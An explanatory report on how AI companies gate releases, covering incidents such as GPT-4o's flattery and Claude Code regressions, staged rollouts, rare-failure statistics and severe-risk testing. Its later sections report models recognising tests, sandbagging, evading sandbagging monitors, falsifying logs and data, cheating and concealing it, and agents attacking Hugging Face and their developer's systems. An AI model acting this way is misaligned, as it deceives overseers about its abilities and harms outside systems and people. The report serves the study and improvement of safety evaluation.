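Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks before changes like these, and released them to small canary groups first. Its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averages would have made the damage even harder to see. If a wrong server spoiled one answer in four and received 0.8% of requests, the overall success rate would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, but a user stuck on that server would lose a quarter of their answers.

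Complaints began in early August, and Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish them from normal variation. It opened an investigation late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change made that day. Its privacy rules, which protect users, also slowed the search by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't reported.

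Anthropic had a fix for the misdirected requests ready on 4 September. It reached all of Anthropic's own service by 16 September, 42 days after the fault began, and Amazon's cloud two days later. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also added a test for unexpected characters and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live system.

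### Why the tests missed them

| Fault | Days until repair | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 5 | No launch test measured it; changes interacted; OpenAI overrode a warning |
| Lower reasoning effort | 34 | Tests showed a loss, and Anthropic accepted it |
| Deleted reasoning | 15 | Tests didn't expose it in resumed sessions; staff used different versions |
| Length limit | 4 | Tests were too coarse; lines of the prompt interacted |
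| Wrong servers | 42 | Tests didn't run continuously on the live system; they were also too coarse |
| Stray characters | 8 | No release test looked for them |
| Dropped tokens | 17 | An old workaround hid a deeper bug |

Some of these faults are easy to test for once somebody knows about them. A few lines of code can search English answers for Thai characters. Sycophancy is harder to test for because a grader has to judge when agreement becomes excessive, but tests for it already existed. In both cases, the company added the test after users had encountered the fault.

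In principle, companies can also fix a difference between the tested system and the live one simply by sending test questions along the same route as users' messages. But the wrong-server fault had already begun when the traffic change of 29 August made it 20 times as common at its peak. Testing a candidate once, before release, can't detect a change that somebody makes to the system three weeks later, so the tests have to keep running after release.

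Interactions between changes are harder to deal with. An update that combines 10 changes has 45 pairs of changes and 1,023 combinations, so no company can test them all. Companies usually test the finished combination instead. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, but it didn't help because none of the tests measured sycophancy. Removing one line or one change at a time, as Anthropic did with its prompt, is a good way to find which one caused the damage, but it also requires a test that detects the damage.

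Tests that are too coarse to detect small drops in performance need more or better questions. A small evaluation can miss a 3% drop because of random variation in its results, and finding rarer faults takes a far larger evaluation.

Overridden warnings are a different problem because the company already has the information. OpenAI's new rule, that an expert's impression can block a launch, would have stopped HH if somebody had applied it. Whether the rule is good depends on how often experts feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI hasn't published figures on that. A company could easily collect them by recording each expert's verdict before every launch and comparing it with what happened.

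None of the companies attributed its problems to too little testing time. The length limit went through weeks of testing, and a few more weeks of the same evaluations would probably have given the same result. This supports one argument for fast release, that waiting alone doesn't make an update safer, but it doesn't show that good offline scores are enough.

### A validator without staging

CrowdStrike, a security company, had a far more damaging failure with ordinary software. Its Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack, and the company updates it in two ways. New versions of the program go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour. These have to arrive quickly because attackers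 change their methods quickly. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that a program called the Content Validator checked these files, and the company then released them without a staged rollout.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule for its Falcon software. The definition listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. The company's tests didn't reveal the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st input, so Falcon never tried to read it. The first four rules sent to customers also used a wildcard there, and they worked.

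On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file with a rule that checked a 21st input. The validator approved the file because it assumed there were 21 inputs. The 21st value wasn't there, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read it.

CrowdStrike had relied on a stress test from March, its trust in the validator, and the four earlier successes, but none of these tested whether the 21st input existed. Even a long record of safe releases is weak evidence that the next one is safe if it does something the earlier ones didn't.

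The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then more than 8 million Windows computers were repeatedly crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later but didn't repair those already crashing. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that it took until 29 July for the number of Windows machines online with Falcon to return to about 99% of its usual level.

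CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added checks to prevent the same crash, and created tests with a real value in every field. It also began sending these files to successively larger groups of machines, with a wait after each step, and gave customers more control over when they receive them. If the company had started with 1% of the affected machines on 19 July and waited an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million.

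### How staged rollout works, and what it costs

Amazon has one of the best-documented systems. Each wave of a release starts with a single server or similar unit, called "one box". After that, a typical rollout replaces at most 33% of the machines in one place at a time, so that the rest can carry the load, as AWS's *[DL.ADS.3] Use staggered deployment and release strategies* explains. Software monitors the release and reverses it if an alarm goes off. Clare Liguori, an engineer at AWS, says the reversal has usually begun before the engineer on duty has logged in.

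Most of a rollout is spent waiting. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* quotes an article in which Liguori described typical soak periods of one hour, 12 hours, and then two to four hours at successive stages. A complete rollout takes four or five business days.

At that pace, a company that runs one rollout at a time can release about once a week, far less often than Anthropic updates Claude Code. A company could run several rollouts at once, but Google strongly advises against it, because the effects of one can contaminate the measurements of another. Anthropic had a similar problem between 26 March and 7 April, when the lower reasoning effort and the deleted reasoning were both making Claude Code worse. A company could instead combine a week's changes into one release, but that would make it harder to tell which change caused a fault and give the changes more chance to interact.

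Slow rollouts can also make a service less safe, because they delay repairs to known flaws. Brooker (2022) makes this point about software in general, and the wrong-server fault is an example. The repair took 12 days to reach all of Anthropic's own service, and some people could have continued to get worse answers meanwhile. (Anthropic doesn't explain how much of the delay was deliberate caution.) Rushing a repair is risky too, and AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* warns against releasing updates in quick succession without a soak period. A rollback avoids much of this problem, because the old version has already been through its own rollout.

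The right length for a soak period depends on how soon a fault shows. Falcon crashed almost immediately, so even a short wait would have been enough. The flattery in GPT-4o took about two days to become clear when all users were exposed to it. The deleted-reasoning bug affected only people who came back to a session after more than an hour, so a one-hour soak would probably have missed it.

A small first stage can also make a fault slower to find. Suppose a company notices a problem only after 1,000 complaints, and one bad conversation in 10,000 leads to a complaint. The company will then notice the problem only after 10 million bad conversations. That might take a day if the new version gets all the traffic, but it would take 100 days at 1%. A staged rollout that depends on complaints therefore delays detection without reducing the number of bad conversations.

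Releasing an update to a small share of users first reduces harm if the company measures those users separately and finds the fault sooner than complaints would reveal it. It also reduces the harm done during delays that don't depend on traffic, such as the hours staff need to understand a problem and reverse the release. In CrowdStrike's case, nearly all the harm came from such a delay.

Google recommends using different measurements at different stages of a release. The first stage should be small and check for obvious problems such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages include more users, so the company can look for subtler changes. Google also advises against watching more than about a dozen measurements, since each one needs a definition of acceptable behaviour and will sometimes raise a false alarm. This limit is awkward for chatbots because they can get worse in many more ways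 than web servers can.

Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that staging its updates through canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. The share would probably be lower for language models, because their faults are seldom as obvious as a crash.

A staged rollout wouldn't have stopped the GPT-4o update without better measurements. The A/B test was already a small first stage, and OpenAI went ahead because of its results. Anthropic used canary groups in 2025 and still missed three faults. A company has to decide which results would make it stop a release, and in these cases the measurements looked normal or better than before.

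Comparing each new version only with the previous one can also hide a slow decline. If each of five updates makes a chatbot slightly more flattering, every comparison might look acceptable. Google suggests also setting absolute limits, such as a maximum error rate. For flattery, the limit would be a fixed score that no version may exceed.

Companies also need to prepare for rollbacks. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes how Amazon checks at every revision that its software can go back safely, because an older version of a program may be unable to read data that a newer version has saved. Chatbots might have a milder form of this problem. After a rollback, the restored model still receives the earlier messages in each conversation, including any flattery from the withdrawn version, and it may continue in the same way.

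### What staging cannot repair

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't roll the model back. It can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. The developer could first offer the model on its own servers for a long trial period, which would reveal many everyday faults while it could still roll the model back. The trial would reveal much less about what people could do by training the model further, since they couldn't do that until they had the weights.

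Even on a company's own servers, a rollback changes only what the model does next. After Anthropic repaired Claude Code, the code Claude Code had written during those weeks stayed in users' projects. A programmer who reads every change might have caught the mistakes, but many people run Claude Code inside automated systems. One user quoted by InfoQ warned that a drop in quality in those systems can go unnoticed until three tasks later.

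Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized, and three died. These cases don't show how much of the harm ChatGPT caused, and most can't be blamed on HH, which was in use for only five days. But ChatGPT had been flattering people before HH, and it continued to after the rollback.

OpenAI had little chance of detecting this from its own data. Its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. After releasing GPT-5, it examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT made them ill. But if OpenAI takes the same measurement before and after each release, it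 can find out, without waiting for users to complain, whether a new version has raised the figure.

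## How rare a failure can a gate detect?

A gate can miss a fault because nobody thought to test for it, as happened with flattery in GPT-4o, or because the fault is too rare to turn up in the test, even when testers are looking for it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a candidate gives a bad reply with probability p, and a company tests it on n independent messages. The chance that all n replies are good is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would be very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

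(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to their fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some were claiming a complication rate of zero when they had simply not had a complication yet. After 300 operations without a complication, a surgeon's true complication rate could still be 1 in 100.

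An AI company can run far more trials than a surgeon, but it also has far more users. If 300,000 test replies include no failure, the failure rate could still be 1 in 100,000. In a hypothetical service that handles a billion messages a day, that would mean 10,000 failures a day. (This multiplication treats messages as independent, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out, so it doesn't describe attackers who adapt.)

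The 10,000 is only an upper bound, and the true number might be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people reuse them in later forecasts or decisions. Drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that didn't occur in any trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make such a side effect look more common than it is. A company that ranked dangers by their upper bounds would rank the least-tested ones highest.

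Clean runs are much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model with a given rate of harmful replies would get through a test without producing any:

| True rate of harm | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
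| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100. Tests of this size are adequate for a harm that occurs once in 100 replies but provide almost no information about one that occurs once in 10,000. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who consider such tests nearly worthless. Kaur's paper is a preprint from a company's laboratory, but the arithmetic is standard and anyone can check it.

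The real ceiling is often higher than 3/n, because test prompts are rarely independent. Writers tend to produce many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. A common correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of variations and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones. The ceiling would rise from 1 in 174 to about 1 in 50, though Kaur cautions that this correction is only approximate. A grader that recognises only half the failures would double the ceiling further.

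### The limit of deployment simulation

OpenAI puts the limit of deployment simulation at about one fault in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would still occur 5,000 times a day among a billion daily messages. A simulation of 200,000 replies would contain no example of it 37% of the time. By the rule of three, OpenAI would need 600,000 replies without the fault to be 95% confident that its rate is below one in 200,000.

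That limit applies to faults OpenAI already has a grader for. New kinds of fault have to be more common before anyone can count on finding them. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. A fault that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear 20 times on average and almost certainly at least ten times, so they took that rate as the lowest they could rule out. If they had looked for one known fault and found none, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 1 in 233,000 on its rate. Not knowing what to look for made the search about seven times less sensitive, even if the audit works as well as they assumed.

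A company that tracks many known faults also has to account for how many it tracks. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) makes this point about safety monitoring in general. If a company tracks 20 faults and sees none of them, it can be 95% confident about each one separately but not about all 20 together. One simple fix is to allow each fault a twentieth of the 5% chance of error, or 0.25%. Since ln(0.0025) ≈ −6, the ceiling on each fault's rate becomes 6/n.

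Many gates use far smaller samples. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the bank Nubank can run a batch of 100 simulated customer conversations in less than ten minutes. If all 100 go well, the failure rate could still be 3%. Running 300,000 conversations in consecutive batches at that speed could take up to three weeks. But 100 conversations are enough to detect faults that affect many conversations. A fault that affects a tenth of them would go undetected in only about one in 38,000 batches. Nubank's simulations caught faults of this sort, such as failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads tool calls.

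### Estimating failures that haven't happened yet

A company can't test a billion messages before every release, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often a failure happens from tests where it rarely appears. They use the fact that a model can respond differently to the same request each time. A dangerous request might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the model to comply, but a test that sends it once will almost always record a refusal.

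Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this chance for each prompt in a test and then study the ten prompts with the highest chances. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each of the ten chances, p, into a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such prompts are, such as one in 100 or one in 1,000.
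3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 10⁶ chance of getting a dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line on this scale is straight, the exponent falls by a third of its current value each time the prompts become ten times rarer. One prompt in 10,000 would have at least a 1 in 460 chance, and one in 100,000 at least a 1 in 60 chance. The company would know that somebody was likely to get a dangerous answer, even though none had appeared in its test.

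Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from much larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts in other settings were less accurate, and the average error across all forecasts for the most dangerous prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The errors were usually on the safe side. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

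Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one specific dangerous sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of wording the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the most dangerous prompt would work more than half the time.

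The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release as the company tested, only more of them. But attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. As with deployment simulation, the assumption is weakest for models with new abilities. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far, but checking this would take up to billions of queries.

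Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a cheaper way to estimate the chance for each prompt. They make a deliberately unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal calculations, collect answers from the copy, and correct for the fact that the copy misbehaves too often. With k answers, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

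where h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge considers answer xᵢ harmful and 0 if not, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the real model would give that answer, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe copy would. If a tenth of the copy's answers are harmful, and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is 1 in 10,000.

They tested this on 313 harmful requests and five small open models, comparing the results with brute-force counts from 10,000 answers per request. Their method matched those counts with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate a failure chance of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, while ordinary sampling would usually find no failures in that many.

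Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The risk also depended heavily on wording. The model Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance after another model reworded the request without trying to defeat Phi-4's safeguards. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that another is safe. Angell and colleagues addressed this by estimating the risk for many wordings at once. Using 30% of the reworded requests, they could predict the highest risk among the other 70%.

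This method requires the model's weights, so a company can use it on its own models, but outsiders can't use it on a closed one. The researchers tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. The unsafe copy also has to fail in the same ways as the real model. If the real model has a rare fault that the copy doesn't show more often, the sample will probably contain no example of it and the estimate will be too low. Both methods reduce the work of measuring a rare fault that somebody has already identified, but they don't help with unknown faults.

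### What frequent releases add

Suppose that 2% of candidates have a serious fault before they reach the gate, and that the gate misses a fifth of those. Each candidate then has a 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4% chance of being a false pass, and the chance of at least one false pass among k candidates is

1 − 0.996ᵏ

This is 1.6% for a company with 4 candidates a year, 18% for one with 50, and 65% for one with 260 (five a week).

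Smaller changes may each carry less risk, but 50 releases a year carry the same total risk as 4 only if the chance of a false pass is 12.5 times lower, or 0.032% per release. If the company is only splitting the same work into more releases, each change is 12.5 times smaller. The total risk then stays the same if the chance of a fault is proportional to the size of the change and the gate still catches the same share of faults.

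Both conditions could fail. Some risks, such as choosing the wrong setting, come with every release regardless of its size. Suppose these risks account for 0.5 of the original 2 percentage points. With 50 small releases, 0.62% of candidates would then have a serious fault instead of 0.16%, and the yearly chance of a false pass would be 6%. Small changes also tend to cause small regressions, which are harder to detect. If the gate missed half of the faults in small changes instead of a fifth, the yearly chance would be 4% even if all the risk shrank with the size of the release.

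The amount of work may also grow, since a company that can release more easily will probably try more things. Some changes, such as a wholly new model, can't be divided into smaller releases.

However, a company should care more about total harm than about the number of false passes. A fault in a small change may be milder, and engineers can find its cause sooner. Fifty releases with a few mild faults could be better for users than four releases with one bad fault, at least when a rollback can fix the faults.

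(The calculation also treats each miss as a separate piece of bad luck. A gate with no test for flattery will pass one flattering candidate after another, so its mistakes will come in runs.)

### Noise in ordinary gates

A gate can miss more than the assumed fifth of serious faults when the fault is a modest decline in quality. Suppose the current version of a coding agent completes 70% of its tasks and the candidate completes 67%. A company would need about 3,750 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, according to the standard formula for comparing two rates. With 500 trials of each, the chance would be about 17%. Anthropic eventually found a drop of about this size, 3%, in Claude Code.

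The company can do much better by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail don't help to tell them apart, so they add no noise. If only the old version passes 5% of the tasks and only the new one passes 2%, the difference is still 3 points, but the company needs only

7.84 × (0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 600 tasks

instead of 3,750. The saving depends on how often the versions agree. If their results on each task had nothing to do with each other, the company would need 3,750 tasks again. An agent that passes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next creates disagreements by chance, so it helps to run each task several times and use the average.

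Comparing two models' failure rates often takes more prompts than showing that one model's rate is below a limit. According to Kaur, a company would need about 4,670 prompts per model to detect reliably that one gives harmful replies 1% of the time and another 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, it would detect this difference in only about 23% of comparisons. Yet if a model gives no harmful replies to the same 520 prompts, that is good evidence that its rate is below 1%.

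### False alarms against false passes

A noisy gate makes two kinds of mistake, and a company can reduce one by accepting more of the other. In the coding agent example without pairing, the gate blocks a candidate if it scores more than a set limit below the current version. A false alarm occurs when the gate blocks a candidate that is as good as the current version, and a false pass occurs when it approves one that is 3 points worse.

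| Largest drop allowed | False alarms, 500 trials | False passes, 500 trials | False alarms, 3,750 trials | False passes, 3,750 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 37% | 25% | 17% | 3% |
| 2 points | 25% | 37% | 3% | 18% |
| 3 points | 15% | 50% | 0.2% | 50% |

With 500 trials, no limit on the allowed drop works well. If the company allows a drop of 1 point and tests 50 harmless candidates a year, it will wrongly block about 18 of them. Rerunning failed tests and accepting candidates that pass the second time would block fewer harmless ones, but it would raise the share of bad candidates that pass from 25% to 44%. Moving the limit also reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas running more trials reduces both. But if the limit equals the drop that matters, the test will miss half of such drops no matter how many trials the company runs.

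Where to set the limit depends on how bad each mistake would be. Kaur gives a rule for a gate that allows no harmful replies during the test. Suppose a company thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful replies 1% of the time, which would be unacceptable, or 0.5%, which would be acceptable. Suppose it also considers releasing the unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. It should then release only if the test makes the 1% rate at least 100 times less likely than the 0.5% rate, which takes 915 replies with none harmful. If the rates were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, it would take about 92,000.

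Under the same rule, a routine change might need less testing. If the company had good reason beforehand to put the chance of the higher rate at only 2%, about 140 clean replies would be enough in the first case. This supports quick gates for small changes, but only if the 2% is right. A company that underestimates this chance will test too little, and its short tests are unlikely to reveal the mistake.

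### Using the same test again and again

A company that releases often will probably reuse its test tasks, and this gradually makes the scores too favourable. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a prompt on the same 500 tasks, and every version would complete 70% of tasks in the long run. Chance moves each score by about 2 points, so the best of the 20 will typically score about 74%. The team picks that version and reports a gain of 4 points, but it completes only about 70% of new tasks. The effect is smaller if the versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks, because chance then makes their scores differ less.

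The same thing happens more slowly over a year of releases. Each time a candidate fails, engineers look at the failed tasks and make changes until the candidate passes. Some of these changes fix a general weakness, and others only improve results on those tasks. Both raise the score, so the company can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement is real.

Reusing prompts also undermines the rule of three. A company that runs 50 candidates on the same 6,000 prompts collects 300,000 replies but tests only 6,000 situations. Rerunning those prompts can't find a dangerous prompt that isn't among them. Over time, a growing share of the faults that get past the gate will be ones its prompts don't trigger.

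One remedy is to keep some tasks secret from the people who build the product and use them only for the final decision. Kaur suggests that independent bodies should maintain these sets and control access to them. Even a secret set becomes less reliable if the company sees the result every week and adjusts its work in response. Another remedy is to collect new tasks for each release. Deployment simulation makes this fairly easy, because a company can draw a new sample of recent conversations for every candidate.

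New tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so last month's score is no longer a fair comparison. The company has to run the current version on the new tasks too, which roughly doubles the computing required but lets it compare the two versions task by task.

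## Can a gate be trusted with severe dangers?

If a model that could help someone start an epidemic passes the gate, the company may not discover the mistake until an epidemic occurs, possibly years later. A/B tests and rollbacks are little use against such a danger, so the company has to rely mainly on tests before release.

A company can't learn much about such a gate from its own record either. If it has released 30 models and none has contributed to a catastrophe, then by the rule of three, the chance of catastrophe per model could still be as high as 10%. It can only get a longer record by releasing more models.

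For severe risks, developers run alignment evaluations and capability tests for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws. Running more trials doesn't help with either kind if the model behaves differently because it is being tested or if the questions are too easy for it.

### Models that recognise a test

Simulated deployments have largely avoided evaluation awareness in ordinary chat. Tests for severe risks usually need staged scenarios, which are easier to recognise.

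*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces this awareness through part of the training of OpenAI's o3. During one stretch of reinforcement learning, the rate at which the model's written reasoning identified alignment evaluations as tests of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI hadn't trained it on such tests, and its safety training hadn't begun. Later OpenAI models also reasoned more about grading and monitoring as their training went on. Working out how someone will grade a task helps a model earn reward, so more training may keep producing the habit.

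The effect on behaviour is less clear. In one test, o3 fills in a private survey and then has to give a copy to a safety board. The scenario makes clear that the board will deny o3 upgrades if its answers seem too power-seeking. As training continued, o3 reasoned more and more about hidden checks, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

Another test puts the model under pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of that stretch of training and o3's release, misbehaviour in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether safety training taught o3 to act well for good reasons or whether o3 just stopped writing down its thoughts about the test.

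Capability tests have a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. When the researchers told o3 that a high score would block its deployment, the released version sandbagged in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% before the later training. That rate is too low to hide a large ability, but it could keep a model's score below a threshold it would otherwise narrowly exceed. For example, if a model could score 65% on a test with a threshold of 60%, but deliberately failed 10.8% of the questions it could answer, it would score about 58%.

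According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 also sandbagged in some tests to avoid losing abilities, although it was deceptive less often than o3. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, the model evaded monitors designed to detect sandbagging. The test shows that Astra can hide an ability when told to, but not whether it would do so on its own initiative.

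Anthropic has tested the effect of awareness more directly, by suppressing patterns inside a model that are associated with recognising a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes its finding that Opus 4.6 then became modestly more willing to go along with misuse and harmful instructions, while most other results hardly changed. Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attacker. thezvi thinks it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right.

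*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of similar work on Claude Mythos Preview, reports nearly the same pattern. It adds that the altered model still misbehaved less than the unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For these models, awareness seems to have made the scores somewhat too favourable without reversing them. The problem may be growing, since Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

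Apollo's results for Astra are harder to interpret. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at its own maximum effort. It also behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Because Astra's test awareness was high and Apollo had only three days for its tests, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

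Two tests of whether Astra stays within its task produced very different results. OpenAI planted forbidden targets in extremely hard cyber challenges. Sol made a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of its attempts at maximum effort. Astra never did, so a company that ran only this test would have put the rate near zero. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, simulated a somewhat similar situation. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions clearly ruled out using the internet.

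AISI doesn't know how dangerous this makes Astra, because the model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it concludes that its surroundings are simulated, it might be harmless outside a test, but only if it never mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

METR (2026) was partly reassured because Sol's faults were visible. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but OpenAI noticed and told METR, so the company would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR might worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, because that model could have learned to evade detection. An outside evaluator can't distinguish evasion from real improvement without deep access to the company's internal systems.

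### Tests that run out of hard questions

METR measures ability partly by a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. It expresses the length as the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026, METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which depended on how it scored the attempts in which Sol cheated:

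| Scoring of attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest figure in the table, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

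The scoring matters because an attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. Leaving out its cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

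METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable for a model that seems close to the trend, but it would be a poor way to detect a model that had jumped ahead of the trend.

Evaluators can write harder tasks, but this is slow, because timing a skilled person on a 200-hour task takes five weeks of work. A cautious company doesn't have to wait, because it can treat a result that is too high to measure as a failed test. A test at its ceiling leads to a false pass only if the company treats an inconclusive result as evidence of safety.

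### Evidence that takes months

For biological risks, a developer wants to know whether a model helps people do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. The most direct way to find out is a randomised trial. Hong and colleagues ran one with 153 novices in mid-2025 and published the results in February 2026. The core task was completed by 5.2% of the people with AI help and 6.6% of those without it.

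This result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it is imprecise. If the two groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, according to the formula for sizing an A/B test.

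The delay is a bigger problem for a company that releases often. At the median pace in Epoch AI's capabilities index, the leading model would have changed about four times between the trial and its publication. The trial provides no direct evidence about those newer models, or about what trained biologists could do with any of them.

A slow trial is more useful if researchers also give its models a quick automated test, which they can then repeat on new models. If a new model scores about the same, the trial's result probably still applies. If it scores much higher, researchers need another trial to be sure what the increase means in a laboratory. Automated tests can therefore extend a trial's evidence to several releases of similar models, but not to a much more capable model.

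### Dangers before release

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no release gate would have applied to it.

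OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, as is common in capability tests, which made the test riskier than the product. It later found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when given ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

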